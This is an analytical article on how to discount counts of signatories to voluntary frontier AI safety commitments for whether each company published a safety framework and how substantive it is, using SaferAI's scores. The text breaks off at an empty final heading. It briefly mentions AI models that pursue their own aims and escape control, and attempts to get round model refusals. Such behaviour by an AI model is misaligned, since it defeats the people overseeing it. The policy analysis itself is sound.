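# Adjusting counts of AI safety signatories for the strength and observance of their commitments

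## What a count of signatories measures

In AI policy, a voluntary regime is a set of safety commitments that companies choose to join. Governments have sponsored several since 2023, each with a list of signatories, the companies that have publicly agreed to it. Officials have treated the length of such a list and the famous names on it as a sign of how much of the industry the regime covers. When the UK and South Korea announced sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) said that the sixteen "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world". A signatory list does not show how much each company then required of itself, or whether the company kept to it.

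### Why governments sought voluntary commitments

These regimes concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, pointed out that only the organisations developing such models were testing their safety, and said that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". His main answer was a state body to test models, the AI Safety Institute. Voluntary commitments could fill some of the remaining gap. In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), written for the meeting Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park that November, the UK government welcomed voluntary measures that companies could adopt quickly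 and "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology improved. The US had taken a similar approach, and by September 2023 fifteen companies had made commitments to the White House. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented these as steps to take while the White House worked on regulation.

National law also stops at the border, and frontier developers are spread over several continents. Lee Jong Ho, South Korea's science minister, said at the time of the Seoul announcement that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 2026 (Government.nl, 2026) makes the same argument.

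Some supporters saw the commitments as a trial run for regulation. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that companies can try out rules in practice and find which ones work, giving regulators tested rules to build on. Several of the experts quoted in the UK government's Seoul press release took this view too. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, which is a more modest benefit but more relevant to counting signatories.

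The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a few jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, that have begun to turn parts of the voluntary practice into legal duties. But governments still collect signatures. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. The administration announced no means of enforcing it, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November, ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which contains no shared risk limits and which Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the ten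 Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are the best case for studying coverage, because every signatory promised to publish a document that outsiders could read and compare.

### What companies agreed to in Seoul

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported their names when the UK government updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the follow-up summit in Paris. This mixed group of twenty includes Nvidia, which mainly designs chips; Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating code and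 research; and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates.

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the main commitments. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Under paragraph III, they describe the measures that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or tightening security. Under paragraph IV, they set out in advance the process they will follow if a model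 reaches a threshold anyway. If no mitigation can bring the risk back below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this, assign people and resources to it, report publicly on how they are implementing it, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking their work. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025, to show how it had met the commitments.

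The Seoul text leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text sets no penalty for a breach and assigns no outside body to check for breaches. One useful constraint is that people inside or outside the company should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company that writes a threshold too vague to test has fallen short of the text, even if it published on time.

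### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts. Companies give the document different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

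Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a company fears that a future model could coach a malicious person with no expert training through making and releasing a biological weapon, so it names that ability as a tripwire. The company may offer a model with that ability to the public only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting the coaching. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. If the company cannot do both, it should not deploy or keep the model.

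Putting an if-then commitment into practice requires testing both the "if" and the "then". The ideal test of the "if" would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment responsibly. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. A careful framework therefore triggers safeguards early, leaving a buffer between the test result and the feared ability. To test the "then", the company can hire a team to attack its safeguards and treat them as sufficient only if the attackers fail.

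METR identifies nine elements that recur across companies' frameworks: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a schedule for testing, internal or external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Not every framework has all nine, and two that share an element can require very different things. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's framework halts further development at its highest risk tier until the company's safeguards meet a set standard, while Nvidia's calls for a detailed risk assessment and an independent committee's approval at that tier.

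The Carnegie primer says the commitment in its example would reduce risk if the company made it operational in a sensible way and adhered to it. These two conditions are separate. Substance is how much a framework requires of the company and how precisely, while observance is how far the company keeps its commitments.

### Nominal coverage

Nominal coverage is the share of companies, or of some weighted total, that belongs to signatories, regardless of what their commitments contain. Give each company i a weight wᵢ, and let sᵢ be 1 if the company has signed and 0 if it has not. Then

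N = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where both sums run over every company considered. With equal weights this is just the number of signatories divided by the number of companies. Weights can also reflect size, by revenue, users or computing power, and the choice can matter a lot. Take four invented companies of sizes 50, 30, 10 and 10, and suppose that all but the largest sign. Equal weights give nominal coverage of 75 percent. Size weights give 50 percent.

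Weighting companies by size makes sense if bigger developers pose more of the risk, which is plausible, but it adds a second set of contestable numbers. Adjusted coverage is nominal coverage discounted for substance and observance. The calculations in later sections give every company a weight of 1, so that any gap between nominal and adjusted coverage comes from the discount alone.

The denominator needs to be chosen as carefully as the weights. The Seoul regime's nominal coverage of its own twenty signatories is 100 percent by definition, so the figure is uninformative. Adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has not signed, lowers coverage to 20 out of 21, or about 95 percent. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in December 2024 DeepSeek joined sixteen other Chinese firms in a domestic pledge with strong similarities to the international ones. Whether DeepSeek counts as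 covered therefore depends on which regime the count is about.

A fixed denominator also makes it possible to compare regimes, and a regime with more signatories can have lower coverage. If the denominator is the twenty Seoul signatories, the September 2026 White House pledge has nominal coverage of 30 percent, because all six of its companies are among the twenty. The Paris Call has ten company signatories but nominal coverage of only 25 percent, because only five of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) are among the twenty.

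### Four steps from signature to observance

Careful choice of weights and denominator still leaves sᵢ at 0 or 1, and a good deal can happen to a commitment after the signature. For the Seoul regime it helps to separate four steps:

1. Signed: the company is on the list. Anyone can check this in a minute.
2. Published: the company has issued a safety framework, as twelve of the twenty had by December 2025 on METR's count.
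3. Substantive: the framework commits the company to something definite enough to limit what it does. Judging this means reading the document against some set of criteria, and readers can disagree.
4. Observed: the company does what its framework and the regime require. Evidence here is thin. Bengio and colleagues put the shortage of outside assessments down to the newness of most frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits.

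Each step is harder to verify than the one before, which probably explains why public discussion so often focuses on the signature. A company with a vague framework can observe it perfectly because almost nothing it does would count as a breach, so a record of observance means little until someone has checked what the framework requires.

Two invented signatories, Alder and Birch, each publish a framework before the deadline. Alder's requires it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, sets the score at which extra safeguards apply, and bars release until an outside team has tried and failed to break those safeguards. Its next model exceeds the score, and the outside team breaks the safeguards in a week, so Alder holds the model back for two months while it repairs them. Birch's framework, a few pages long, commits it to "consider appropriate mitigations" for models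 that pose significant risks, but includes no test or threshold. Birch releases its next model without assessing it for severe risks. That breaches paragraph I of the Seoul text, but Birch can fairly say that it has not broken its own framework.

If Alder and Birch are in an industry of four companies and the other two have signed nothing, nominal coverage is 50 percent. It would still be 50 percent if Birch adopted Alder's framework and followed it, or if Alder did no more than Birch. To distinguish these cases, the measure needs to multiply each signatory's weight by a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how far the company went beyond signing.

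## From signing to publishing a safety framework

The simplest discount removes every signatory that has not delivered the document it promised. Let pᵢ be 1 if company i has published a safety framework and 0 if it has not. Coverage then becomes

Σ wᵢsᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is a threshold rule, which counts a signatory fully if it meets a set standard and otherwise not at all. It can be applied without judging how good a framework is. The count depends on the date chosen, because some companies published late, and on the meaning of "published", because some signatories issued documents that only partly fit the promise.

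### Delivery at the February 2025 deadline

Frameworks were due by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. On 19 February The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The tracker checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had a risk evaluation policy in place by the deadline, and whether it had publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul promise. Ten of the sixteen failed on at least one component, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. The Midas Project also gave the companies letter grades. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

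Ten of the original sixteen companies did not fully comply by the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), classes four of them as partly compliant and six as noncompliant. Coverage at the deadline was therefore 6/16, or about 38 percent, if only full compliance counts, and 10/16, or about 63 percent, if partial compliance also counts.

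The letter grades are less useful for this purpose because they reflect both whether a company delivered a framework and how good it is. The Midas Project criticised the risk thresholds of every company it reviewed, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete, which helps explain why six companies met every component but none earned an A. The grades also depend on one watchdog's judgement, whereas two people checking whether a document exists should usually agree.

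### The count in December 2025

Ten months after the deadline, METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All are Seoul signatories except Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, a signatory. Frameworks therefore covered 60 percent of the twenty signatories, compared with the nominal 100 percent from counting signatures alone.

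Six of the eight companies missing from the list had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had issued a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Ten of the twelve companies on METR's list are original signatories, probably the same ten that had complied at least partly in February. If so, almost none of the original signatories that missed the deadline caught up during the rest of the year. The other two companies, Magic and Nvidia, signed late. 01.AI and MiniMax also signed late and are not on the list. They had only three days to write a framework before the deadline, but by December they had had ten months.

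The deadline does seem to have had some effect on the companies that met it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in a November 2025 update in *International AI Safety Report* that at least twelve companies had frameworks, and that the number had more than doubled during the year. That growth implies that few companies had a framework when 2025 began, so several of the ten probably published in the weeks before the summit. Companies may also have been preparing for new laws in Europe and California, and the timing alone cannot separate the two motives.

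### Changes in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, grades nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index lists seven of the nine as Seoul signatories. Of these, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) had not, nearly sixteen months after the deadline.

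These nine companies make a useful second denominator because the Institute chose them mainly for the capability of their models. Nominal coverage of the nine is 7/9, or 78 percent, since DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. Counting only companies that published a framework lowers coverage to 5/9, or 56 percent. This drop of 22 percentage points is smaller than the 40-point drop for the twenty signatories because most of the signatories that failed to publish are not leading developers.

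The evidence for the other six companies without frameworks is older. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, conference paper, June 2026) also reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese ones. But its count of twelve published frameworks dates from December 2025, so it does not update the figure. Carrying 60 percent forward to the end of 2026 assumes that IBM, Samsung, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute have published nothing suitable since.

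Some developers are now legally required to publish a safety framework, so publication no longer necessarily shows a voluntary commitment. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework on catastrophic risks and follow it. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two days before the California law took effect, xAI replaced its existing document with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which opens by stating that it complies with the new law. The company issued another version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), on 30 June 2026.

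A company that is legally required to publish a framework still keeps its Seoul promise by publishing one, so pᵢ stays at 1. But this is much weaker evidence that the voluntary regime is working, because the company would have had to publish anyway. From 2026 onward, signatories that these laws don't cover provide better evidence, and Mistral AI and Z.ai may be two of them.

### Late frameworks

xAI first published a draft. When the Future of Life Institute released an earlier edition of its ratings, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), that July, it still described xAI's framework as a draft. The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), carries the date 20 August 2025, which is 191 days after the deadline. (xAI also dropped some of the draft's thresholds along the way, a separate problem that belongs with weakened commitments.)

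xAI's pᵢ should be 0 until the final version of its framework appears and 1 from then on. Coverage describes the state of an industry at a given time, and by September 2025 outsiders could read xAI's framework and compare the company's conduct with it. There is a case for a permanent zero, since the promise included a date and xAI missed it, but that would make xAI look the same as Mistral AI, which has published no framework. Missing the deadline breached the Seoul commitments, so it should count against xAI's observance, and deducting it here as well would penalise the company twice.

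The draft should not count, though a lenient reader might accept it. A company that labels its framework a draft has not yet said it will be bound by it. Assuming the other eleven companies on METR's list had published by July 2025, excluding the draft puts coverage at 55 percent that month and 60 percent at the end of August.

### Documents that only partly fit the promise

Samsung published a document that it called a framework, but the signatories promised one "focused on severe risks" (as reproduced by AGORA), meaning risks from frontier models. An AI model that runs on a phone has to be far smaller than a frontier model. A framework for such models can be sensible and still leave out the systems that the Seoul commitments were about, so Samsung should get 0.

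IBM's summary is harder to score because it may describe real safety work, possibly more than some companies with frameworks do. But it describes existing practice, and most of the Seoul promises concern the future: the thresholds companies will not cross, and what they will do if a model reaches one. IBM could drop any practice in its summary next month without breaking a promise. The summary partly fulfils the separate Seoul promise to report publicly on implementation, but as a framework it should also get 0.

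Anyone who wants to restrict the count to frontier developers should choose the list before looking at which companies published, as the Future of Life Institute's selection does in effect. IBM and Samsung might answer that they do not build frontier models and so have nothing to write a framework about. Excluding them for that reason would leave 12 of 18 companies, or 67 percent, but coverage would rise without any company publishing a new framework. The same excuse could also apply to companies that did publish, since Nvidia mainly designs chips and Magic is a start-up, yet both wrote frameworks.

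Rejecting Samsung's document for its subject raises the question of whether to reject Cohere's too. According to METR's summary, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegally discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but not biological or chemical weapons or loss of control over a model. It is better to count Cohere as having published a framework and discount the narrow scope when rating the text, because the framework does concern Cohere's frontier models and malware can do severe damage. A stricter reader could conclude that the document does not focus on severe risks and remove Cohere, leaving eleven companies.

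The three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai, chose to sign an international commitment with a publication requirement. Their documents are missing, and domestic regulation does not fulfil that requirement. Some would still make a further exception for them because China already regulates advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in July 2025 that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance for this reason. Zhang and colleagues describe rules that require providers of public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment before release, but add that China's measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophic ones.

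### Frameworks that only a regulator holds

The hardest case is a company that has given its framework to a regulator but has not published it. This can happen under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who follow the code must write a "Safety and Security Framework" before placing a model on the European market. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, explained that this is essentially a frontier safety framework and that companies provide it to the European Commission's AI Office. A signatory could therefore have a detailed framework that few people outside the company have read.

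Two of the eight companies missing from METR's list have signed the Code. The Future of Life Institute lists Mistral AI as a signatory, and the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists IBM. Signing does not prove that either company has a framework. The safety chapter is for developers whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, so a company without such a model can sign the Code and have no framework to submit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Before August 2026, a company that was required to send the AI Office a framework and had not done so faced little immediate risk.

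If the AI Office confirmed that it held a framework from Mistral AI, that would be good evidence of delivery. In one respect it would be better evidence than a page on the company's website, because the Commission can demand information and order a model's recall. It would still not fulfil the Seoul promise, which was to publish the framework. Part of the reason for publishing was to let outsiders check a company's conduct against its own thresholds, and they cannot do that with a document that only the regulator can read. They also could not rate the framework's substance, which the next discount requires.

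A framework that only a regulator holds should get 0 in a count of published frameworks. It could reasonably get 1 in a different measure, such as the share of developers with a framework that some competent body has read. That score should require the regulator or the company to confirm the submission, because a signature on the Code is not enough evidence of it.

### How far the count moves

The table applies several readings to the position in December 2025, with equal weights and the twenty Seoul signatories as the denominator.

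| What counts as delivery | Change from METR's list | Companies | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published framework with capability thresholds | Removes Cohere, Naver and Nvidia | 9 | 45% |
| A published framework focused on severe risks, read strictly | Removes Cohere | 11 | 55% |
| A published framework for frontier models | None | 12 | 60% |
| Any published document offered as a framework or summary of practice | Adds IBM and Samsung | 14 | 70% |
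| As above, or a signature on the EU Code | Adds Mistral AI | 15 | 75% |

The range is wide, from 45 to 75 percent, mostly because of disagreement about what the documents contain rather than whether they exist. The 45 percent figure already depends on a test of substance. The most defensible figure for publication alone is 60 percent. It counts companies with a final, public framework that covers their frontier models and sets out what they will do, and it leaves the quality of those provisions for a separate discount.

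That separate discount is necessary because the twelve frameworks differ greatly. Six of them (those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) contain all nine elements in METR's comparison, while Cohere's contains four. Even an element that is present can mean little. xAI's August 2025 framework contains quantitative thresholds, but its opening describes them as ones the company "may utilize". A count of published frameworks ignores these differences and counts each company as 1. To find out what each document commits its company to, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low enough to suggest that 60 percent is too high.

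## Rating the substance of published frameworks

In a study released in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on METR's list on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. One could discount a count of signatories for substance by multiplying each company by its score, but whether that makes sense depends on what the scores measure. Each score is an average of 65 separate judgements about a document.

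The raters read only the frameworks. For SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, they had also looked at research papers and at model cards, the documents in which companies describe individual models. Stelling and colleagues stopped doing this because a paper may record something a company did once, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it. Including other documents could also have favoured companies that publish a lot. Reading only the frameworks suits the Seoul regime because the framework is the document that signatories promised.

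### How a framework becomes a percentage

The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong, including how it models the steps from a dangerous ability to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model had come too close to that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and how the company monitors whether they still work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

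Each criterion has a checklist of what a framework should contain, and raters compare the text with it to choose one of seven scores. A framework gets 0 if it never mentions the subject, 10 percent for a bare acknowledgement, 25 percent for limited information, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, 75 percent for one with only minor gaps, 90 percent for complete treatment, and 100 percent for exemplary treatment. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the team thinks that distinguishing a minimal mention from no mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts.

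One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then checked that every score had a sound rationale and that the raters had treated the companies alike. The team kept revising until little disagreement remained. It published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, so anyone who disputes a score can look up the passage that explains it. But all the reviewers belonged to the team, and because they settled the scores by discussion, the final scores don't show how much team members disagreed at first.

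The overall score is a weighted average:

S = Σ vₖxₖ

Here xₖ is the score on criterion k and vₖ is that criterion's share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. The criteria form a tree, so each share is the product of the weights on the branches leading to it. The team chose the weights based on how important it thought each practice was for managing risk.

In a few places the team took the higher of two scores instead of averaging them. For example, a company that has independent experts verify its security measures can get full credit for them even if its own description of them lacks detail. No company gained from this rule on security or on safeguards against misuse, because none scored higher for outside verification than for its own description.

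### Risk tolerance, from text to score

Risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI's ideal is to state it as a number, such as less than a 1 percent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

Meta scored best on this part of the study. Its framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company must strive to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The easiest of the three criteria for defining a risk tolerance requires a clear statement, which can be in words, of the maximum acceptable risk in each domain. The raters gave Meta 75 percent. A harder criterion requires probabilities, and Meta scored 10 percent because it only expresses a hope that sharing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks. The hardest requires the company to state its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, both in numbers,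 and every company, including Meta, scored 0.

The table follows these scores up the tree. Each weight is the item's share of the next level up.

| Item | Weight | Meta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance described at least in words | 33% | 75% |
| Tolerance with probabilities | 33% | 10% |
| Tolerance as severity multiplied by probability | 33% | 0% |
| Subtotal: tolerance defined | 80% | 28% |
| Process for setting the tolerance | 20% | 0% |
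| Subtotal: setting a risk tolerance | 35% | 22% |
| Putting the tolerance into practice | 65% | 29% |
| Total: risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 27% |

Since risk analysis is a quarter of the overall score, everything Meta wrote about its tolerance adds about 2 points to its final 21.

The raters' scores on the easiest criterion are open to argument. Meta got 75 percent for descriptions that look less exact than xAI's figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI got only 50 percent because it set no tolerance for losing control of a model. OpenAI also got 50 percent. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining the terms, and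 got 10 percent. Swapping Meta's and xAI's scores on this criterion would change each company's overall score by about half a point.

### The scores

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
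| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
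| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provision any company has adopted on each criterion. One abstract of the study lists it as 51 percent. In the latest full text, the ceilings for the four dimensions average 53.75 percent, so the correct figure for that version is 54 percent.

Small gaps between companies mean little. An average criterion carries about 1.5 percent of the total weight, so raising one score from 25 to 50 percent adds about 0.4 points to the overall figure. Two or three such changes could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Changing the weights affects the ranking more. Leaving out governance and averaging the other three dimensions would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 33 to 29, and drop G42 from third place to fifth. G42's position deserves some caution anyway because SaferAI helped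 write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

Cohere's narrow scope, which a count of published frameworks does not reflect, lowers its score here only slightly, because coverage of known risks makes up 5 percent of the total. Cohere got 10 percent on that criterion, and matching OpenAI's 75 percent would have added about 3 points. Its framework also scored badly on most other criteria.

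Some of the frameworks behind these scores have since been replaced. The team rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026 and no longer includes the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). xAI has replaced its August 2025 framework twice. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The March figures describe the substance of the frameworks around the end of 2025, and Anthropic's 34 percent does not apply to its current policy.

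Overall scores had hardly moved since SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. Anthropic went from 35 to 34 percent, Meta from 22 to 21 and xAI from 18 to 16, while OpenAI stayed at 33 and Google DeepMind at 20. But at least one criterion became stricter over the same period. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives earlier scores for five companies on whether they define, at least in words, the thresholds that signal rising risk. Three got 90 percent and two got 50 percent. The criterion then required thresholds for "most risks", but the later version requires them for all risks, and no company got more than 50 percent on it. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so at least one of the companies that had scored 90 percent got a lower score without changing its text. Stelling and colleagues intend their method to stay fixed so that others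 can track companies over time, but anyone doing so would need to compare the criteria as well as the totals.

### Why hedged wording lowers a score

Birch, the hypothetical company, has a framework so vague that the company could hardly violate it. Stelling and colleagues score discretionary language such as "may consider" lower because a framework is partly meant to settle, before a risk appears, what the company will do, so that its staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan.

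Other phrases leave some duty in place but let the company set its limits. G42 says it will seek outside experts' advice on its safeguards "as deemed appropriate", so outsiders cannot tell when the advice was due. Meta promises security for its most dangerous models only as far as it is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Outsiders cannot check this because they do not know what the security costs or how much Meta could reasonably spend.

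Hedging affects the ranking. Google DeepMind lists safeguards that it "may include" once a model becomes dangerous, and it hedges many other provisions in the same way. Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason its framework scores slightly below Meta's, although Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in broader ratings of the two companies.

The raters did not always penalise hedging heavily. One criterion is whether a company will stop development if its safeguards fall short. OpenAI got 50 percent for committing to halt development at its highest risk tier. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues describe this as heavily hedged, yet xAI also got 50 percent. That looks too generous, since xAI could leave the system running in every case without breaking its word.

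Companies can reasonably defend flexible wording because the science is young, and a rule written today may turn out to require the wrong test or a useless safeguard. Some people argue that rigid commitments can also distort a company's assessment of risk, presumably because admitting that a model is dangerous would trigger an expensive obligation. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be appropriate if a framework is mainly a tool for internal learning. It is less appropriate if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. A measure of coverage needs the second kind of framework because it counts a company as covered based on what the company has bound itself to do.

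A company can make up for some of the discretion its framework allows by letting independent auditors verify what it does. The raters gave credit for this on some criteria, though few companies had firmly committed to such audits.

### What most frameworks leave out

Some practices are missing from nearly every framework. The table gives the best score on each of five criteria or groups of criteria, and its share of the overall score.

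| Practice | Best score | Companies at 0% | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for unknown risks before release | 10% | 9 of 12 | 5% |
| Risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability | 0% | 12 of 12 | 2.3% |
| Internal audit | 50% | 7 of 12 | 2.5% |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report their findings | 0% | 12 of 12 | 0.2% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 50% | 1 of 12 | 3.3% |

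Frameworks mostly deal with a short list of known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amazon, G42 and Nvidia hint that their testing might reveal others, but no company commits to a process for finding them. This is a serious weakness in a policy built on if-then commitments, because an unlisted danger triggers no safeguard. It is also avoidable, since an early version of OpenAI's framework set up a workstream to identify new categories of risk as they emerged.

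The lack of measurable limits goes beyond risk tolerance. Many companies set a threshold at "meaningful uplift", or meaningful help to someone trying to cause harm, without specifying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI is more precise about AI that speeds up its own development. Its threshold is a generational improvement in a model, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. An outsider with the right data could check that. No framework scored above 10 percent for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

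Plans for keeping control of a model that pursues its own aims are also thin, with a median score of 6 percent. Companies tend to describe research they are doing rather than measures they will apply.

An internal audit function is a team within the company that checks whether the controls work and is independent of the people who run the risky activity. Microsoft scored highest of the twelve because its framework falls under the company's general arrangements for independent internal audit, though it is unclear from the wording whether the auditors examine AI risks or only paperwork. Promises of external audit are more common. G42 scored 90 percent for committing to one every year. Anthropic scored 75 percent for a review roughly once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures.

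All twelve companies scored 0 for outside evaluators' freedom to report. To score here, a framework has to guarantee that outsiders who test a model or its safeguards can report their findings independently. Without that guarantee, a company can try to tone down or suppress a bad result. This also makes it harder to check whether a company keeps its commitments, because outside tests are one of the few ways to find out.

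SaferAI's weights barely reflect that gap. A company that gave evaluators complete freedom would add less than a fifth of a percentage point to its overall score. A watertight commitment to halt development would add at most 3.3 points, although the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high is the strongest one in the Seoul text. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well a framework fulfils the Seoul commitments. The scores on individual criteria are more useful, and readers could average them using different weights.

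### The peer ceiling

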